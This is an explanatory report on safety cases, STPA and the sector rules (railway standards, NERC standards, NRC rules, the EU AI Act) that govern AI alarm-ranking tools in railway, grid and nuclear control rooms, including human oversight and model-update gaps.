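Nancy Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, has been a prominent critic of safety cases. In 2011 she argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. For example, they would report the 29 successful crews but might leave out a crew that failed, on the grounds that "the simulator wasn't working properly that day". She preferred that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

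The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the best-known example. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Defenders of safety cases reply that these are faults in how people write them. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them but make them shorter and concentrate them on the risks, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". Supporters also argue that weak reasoning is easier to find in a written argument than in a completed checklist. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed a method in which engineers must record possible objections, called defeaters, and answer each one.

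The criticism seems right about the incentive, because a company usually writes a safety case when it wants permission to use something it has already paid for. A column of doubts helps, but developers may fill it with doubts they can easily answer. It is better for people outside the project to write some of the doubts and choose some of the tests. They also need the authority to delay the tool, since on the Cambrian line the independent assessor asked the right question about GEST and then accepted a weak answer.

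STPA does not fully remove the bias either, because analysts who trust a design may think of fewer ways for it to go wrong. There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent more accidents than other methods. Using both seems more sensible than choosing between them. A company can use STPA to find the dangers and a safety case to explain how it has dealt with them.

### What is enough for each system

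The table gives a reasonable minimum for the two invented systems, although legal duties may require more.

| What engineers need to establish | Risk calculator | AI alarm tool |
|---|---|---|
| The output is correct | All 1,024 cases match the published formula | About 30,000 typical floods without a miss, a separate set of difficult floods, and all 4,096 cases for the fixed panel |
| The inputs are correct | Fictional patient records run through the whole record system | Every signal traced to its source, with tests of missing and stuck sensors |
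| The design has no overlooked dangers | A short STPA of how doctors receive and use the score | A full STPA of the tool, the crew and the plant |
| The training was sound | Not applicable, because the program uses a fixed formula | AMLAS evidence on requirements, data, training and verification |
| People use it properly | A small trial with doctors and clear limits on which patients it suits | At least 29 full crews without a failure, including tests with wrong rankings, and a comparison with the old list |
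| A failure does limited harm | A warning to doctors, a correct version to use instead and a way to trace affected patients | The old alarm list, the fixed panel and an independent shutdown system |
| Changes have not made it unsafe | All tests repeated after any change to the formula or codes | All simulated floods repeated, and crew trials too if the rankings or screen change noticeably |
| It remains safe in use | Regular checks with fictional patients and a way to report odd scores | Records of missed alarms and crew behaviour, with regular simulator sessions |

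## Rules for AI in railways, grids and nuclear plants

In late 2026, whether a company needs approval for an AI alarm tool, and from whom, depends mostly on the sector. Britain and North America have no binding rules specifically for AI in control rooms, so these tools come under older rules for railways, grids or reactors. The European Union has a general AI law, but its main duties for these tools will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

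Documents about AI in these sectors also differ in legal force. Laws and licence conditions bind companies. Technical standards usually bind them only if a law or contract refers to the standard. Guidance describes what a regulator will probably accept, and an action plan describes what the regulator intends to do next.

### Railways: safety levels and trained models

In European railway signalling, the standard EN 50126 covers safety and reliability over a system's whole life, EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software. These standards are not laws, but European approval rules and signalling contracts refer to them, so a supplier that ignored them would have to demonstrate safety in some other way.

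The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, the scale from 1 to 4 that applied to speed limits on the Cambrian line. Level 4 means roughly no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and each lower level allows about ten times as many. Engineers cannot show by testing that software meets these limits, because under the 3/*n* rule level 4 would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one system. Even level 1 would take about 340 years, and the alarm software at FirstEnergy had run for that long in total before it failed. For software, the level therefore determines how strictly engineers must specify, write, test and check the program.

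Trained models fit this approach badly. Engineers have to trace each requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it, but no part of a model corresponds to "put the low-level alarm first". They also have to show that their tests have run enough of the code. A simple neural network uses the same few lines of multiplication and addition for every input, so a single test can run all of them and reveal almost nothing about what the model has learned. EN 50128 did list a form of AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at the higher levels, but that entry gives little help in assessing an alarm model.

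The usual solution is to keep the model out of the safety function. For example, an AI tool can suggest a route, but the signaller's command is still checked by the interlocking, conventional logic that refuses to set conflicting routes. A bad suggestion may then delay trains but should not make them collide. This works only if such a barrier exists, and the Cambrian line had no backup to GEST for enforcing temporary speed limits.

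In Britain, the binding rules are the railway safety regulations of 2006, known as ROGS, and the Common Safety Method for risk assessment. A company planning a significant change must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. An independent body then assesses the work. AI alarm tools have little established practice to follow, and estimating their risk directly requires error probabilities that are hard to obtain. Comparison with an existing system is therefore attractive, but the Welsh approval of GEST relied on a French project whose design later changed.

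The Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, does not plan to add special rules for AI. Its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026*, dated 29 May 2026, states that "our role is not to regulate AI itself" and that existing law should apply in a way compatible with AI. Three government ministers asked for the plan in January to help AI "drive economic growth", so part of its purpose is to remove obstacles to AI.

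Two of its six actions concern safety guidance. The first is a Digital Safety Strategy with an accompanying chapter on risks, under which railway companies would manage digital risks the same way as traditional ones. The strategy also calls for closer cooperation between manufacturers and railway companies. The second, due by the end of December 2026, is to update the guidance on how ROGS and the Common Safety Method apply to AI. A review of ROGS had found that few people in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance.

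The Office of Rail and Road began looking for consultants to help with the strategy in November 2025, through the tender *Digital Safety Strategy and Strategic Risk Chapter Development* (2025). In its press release *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail and road* (2026), it promised to publish the strategy by the end of September 2026. No announcement seems to have followed by early October, so companies should treat the strategy as still only planned. In the meantime, the regulator's *SRC Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) includes a section on software integrity.

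The regulator also intends to report by March 2027 on AI in the approval of new trains and infrastructure. The report is to consider companies using AI to produce evidence of compliance and assessors using AI to evaluate it. As with AI-drafted nuclear licence documents, both sides could overlook the same mistake.

### Grids: mandatory standards with a gap for model updates

Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory after the 2003 blackout, and American grid companies can now be fined heavily for violating them. One of NERC's standards, TOP-010, requires a monitor that warns operators when their alarm processor has failed, a safeguard FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. The standard applies whether or not the alarm processor uses a trained model. However, an AI tool that runs normally but leaves an urgent alarm off the screen would probably not count as a failed processor.

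NERC does not appear to have a standard specifically for trained models, and this matters most when a supplier updates one. CIP-010, a cyber security standard, requires companies to keep a baseline record of important computers. It covers the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and companies must authorise and document changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a model update can alter the recommendation an operator sees without changing this baseline. For example, a supplier might retrain a model on its own server while the program in the control room keeps the same version number.

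Ampyx sells advice on these standards, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but this gap follows from what the baseline contains. Even if an update changes the baseline, CIP-010 requires the company to check that its security controls still work, but not that the tool ranks alarms as well as before.

The industry is working on voluntary assessments. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, has started SAFERai.power to help grid companies decide whether an AI tool is ready for use in operations. According to T&D World, the initiative will produce three things:

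- a framework of risks, ways of failing and levels of autonomy
- templates in which suppliers and grid companies document the risks of a tool
- an open-source toolkit for assessing it, with more demanding checks for some uses than for others

The founding members include NERC, MISO, PJM, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Grid companies need AI suppliers' technical knowledge, but those suppliers also have an interest in easy tests. NERC's membership does not make the results binding. Idaho National Laboratory's TAIGR test programme could also supply useful evidence, although a good laboratory result would not establish how a tool performs in a particular control room.

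On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations by 16 November. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for managing AI. The order is binding but does not set a safety standard. Its definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would include an alarm tool.

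### Nuclear plants: old rules and a new strategy

An American nuclear plant can change its control room without NRC approval only if the change passes the screening questions in the rule 10 CFR 50.59. Engineers must consider, for example, whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or could cause a malfunction with a result the plant has not analysed. For an AI tool that ranks alarms, they might argue that a wrong ranking would at worst make the crew start a backup pump late, which the existing safety analysis already covers. The argument fails if the tool could also lead the crew to switch off a pump that the analysis assumes is running.

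If the NRC has to review the change, its staff can use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). The current version, from 2012, has 12 elements, including lessons from past events, analysis of operators' tasks, staffing, training, and trials with full crews in a simulator. It is guidance, so a company may propose another method. It predates current AI tools and is not designed to examine how an AI model was trained, but the crew trials would test much of what matters. The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under a 2025 executive order, so the details may soon change.

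British law sets broader goals. A nuclear site licence requires the company to control changes to the plant according to their importance for safety. ONR's guidance on displays and alarms helps inspectors judge how well the company has done this.

In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It recommends considering both the consequences if the AI fails and how much autonomy it has. Both are low for a program that drafts routine paperwork and high for one that adjusts reactor power. The alarm tool has little autonomy, but its failure could have serious consequences if the crew depends on it. The paper gives developers a sensible starting point but creates no new requirements.

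The NRC is also revising its AI strategy, mainly for its own staff. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that officials want inspectors to spend less time on administration and technical reviewers to find information faster. Staff already use Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house tool called SimplifAI. The revised strategy was still a few months away when officials described it at a workshop in September 2026.

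The NRC is still working out its approach to AI in plants. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said the agency needs to understand what an AI does, "what evidence it supports and how it could fail", and that the agency is considering where regulation may need to change. News that the NRC is adopting AI therefore doesn't show that it has accepted AI in control rooms.

### What the EU AI Act covers

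The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and design the systems to allow human oversight, record their activity automatically, and be appropriately accurate and robust.

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I. Annex III includes safety components used to run road traffic and to supply water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not mention railways.

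The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to apply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The National Law Review confirms that the first date covers critical infrastructure. Systems in use before the date that applies to them are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early.

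For grids, most of the uncertainty is about what counts as a "safety component". A tool that warns of a dangerous overload probably qualifies, while one that forecasts electricity prices probably does not. TenneT's GridOptions is harder to classify because it suggests plans for avoiding overloads but leaves the choice to the operator. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union calls the term crucial for classification and says it should be "targeted". Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the same time. A supplier can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only does preparatory work, but the supplier must document its reasons.

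An alarm tool at a nuclear plant could be high-risk because the plant supplies electricity. The definition of critical infrastructure, taken from a European Union (2022) directive on essential services, covers parts of facilities as well as whole networks. But Annex III does not mention nuclear safety, which has its own European laws, so a tool for the reactor itself is less clearly high-risk than one for the grid.

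Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to railway equipment. The European law on railway equipment is in Section B of Annex I, and the Council of the European Union explains that the Act applies together with the product laws in Section A. For railways, the Commission must instead take the high-risk duties into account when it writes future rules about AI safety components. Although the railway law's place in Annex I seems to make August 2028 the relevant date, that date does not oblige the Commission to write any such rules.

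Some railway tools could still be high-risk because Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. A driver-alertness system, for example, might qualify if the company also used it to judge its drivers' performance.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

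Knowing that AI can be wrong is a weak protection against its errors. A radiologist may know this and still accept a wrong suggestion. An operator's right to override a tool is also of little use if the screen shows no reason to do so. At Three Mile Island, the crew could have closed the block valve at any time but did not realize they needed to.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 could make the duty much stronger if regulators interpret it as requiring evidence. A supplier would then have to test how often crews detect wrong output, using information that does not come from the tool. If regulators accept a training slide and a stop button, the article will add little to what control rooms already have. Suppliers of Annex III infrastructure tools normally carry out the assessment themselves, so the weaker interpretation could easily become normal practice unless regulators check.

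### One alarm tool in three control rooms

Suppose a supplier adapts the hypothetical alarm tool, with its top-five screen, for a British railway, an American grid company and an American nuclear plant.

| | British railway | American grid | American nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main binding rules | ROGS and the Common Safety Method | NERC's reliability and cyber security standards | The plant's licence and NRC regulations |
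| Who checks it before use | The company, and an independent assessor if the change is significant | The company, because NERC does not approve individual tools | The company, and the NRC if the change does not pass the screening questions |
| Evidence about operators | Depends on the hazards in the risk assessment | No specific trial of the tool | Probably full-crew trials if the NRC reviews it |
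| A new version of the model | Another change for the company to assess | May leave the CIP-010 baseline unchanged | Another round of screening questions |
| A similar tool in the EU | Mostly outside the direct high-risk duties | High-risk from December 2027 if it is a safety component | Possibly the same as for the grid |

The grid company could probably introduce the tool fastest. Its operators would need to be competent and its computers secure, but an outside body would not necessarily check whether the operators notice a wrong ranking. This is worrying because a grid has no equivalent of a reactor's automatic shutdown, which stops the chain reaction at once, although the fuel still needs cooling. Disconnecting grid equipment protects that equipment but can put more load on the rest of the grid.

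The nuclear plant faces the most demanding review, but a company could avoid much of it by answering the screening questions leniently. On the railway, how much review is needed depends on whether the company considers the change significant. A manager who describes the tool as "just a new way to sort the list" might decide the change isn't significant, even though the order of the list determines what signallers see first.

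### Sector rules or common AI rules?

Supporters of sector rules can point out that a late warning about a jammed set of points may only delay trains, while one about cooling water can damage a reactor. Railway and nuclear regulators already know the equipment, the crews and the other safeguards. Separate AI rules could also make companies prove the same thing twice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) moves in this direction for machinery by having the Commission add requirements for high-risk AI to the existing machinery law.

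Whether a system uses AI is also a poor basis for deciding which safety rules apply to it. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island, the frozen alarms in Ohio and the GEST terminal in Wales used no trained model, so a law about AI would have covered none of them. A supplier might also replace a well-tested model with thousands of handwritten rules to avoid the extra duties, and the result could be harder to check.

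The case for common rules is that trained models have the same weaknesses in railways, grids and nuclear plants. They can fail when conditions change, a supplier can update them without the operators noticing, and people may trust them too much. If one supplier sells similar models to all three sectors, each regulator may have to discover the same problem separately. A regulator with few AI specialists could also miss weaknesses in a supplier's documents, as Network Rail did with GEST.

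Common rules can also bind the supplier directly. Sector rules mostly bind the company that runs the railway, grid or plant, and its contract with the supplier may not allow it to see the training data or refuse an update. The AI Act places most of its duties on the supplier, the only company that can meet many of them.

Combining common rules with sector regulation seems best. Common rules could require every supplier to identify the model's version, announce changes to the model, publish its known limits and provide test results. The sector regulator would then decide whether the tool is safe with a particular crew and particular equipment. The AI Act allows suppliers to combine some of the Act's paperwork with the paperwork that other European laws require, but FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the Commission's guidelines on those provisions as still to come.

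Regulators could close some gaps without waiting for a general AI law. For example, NERC could add the model's version to the CIP-010 baseline and require grid companies to repeat their alarm tests whenever the version changes.
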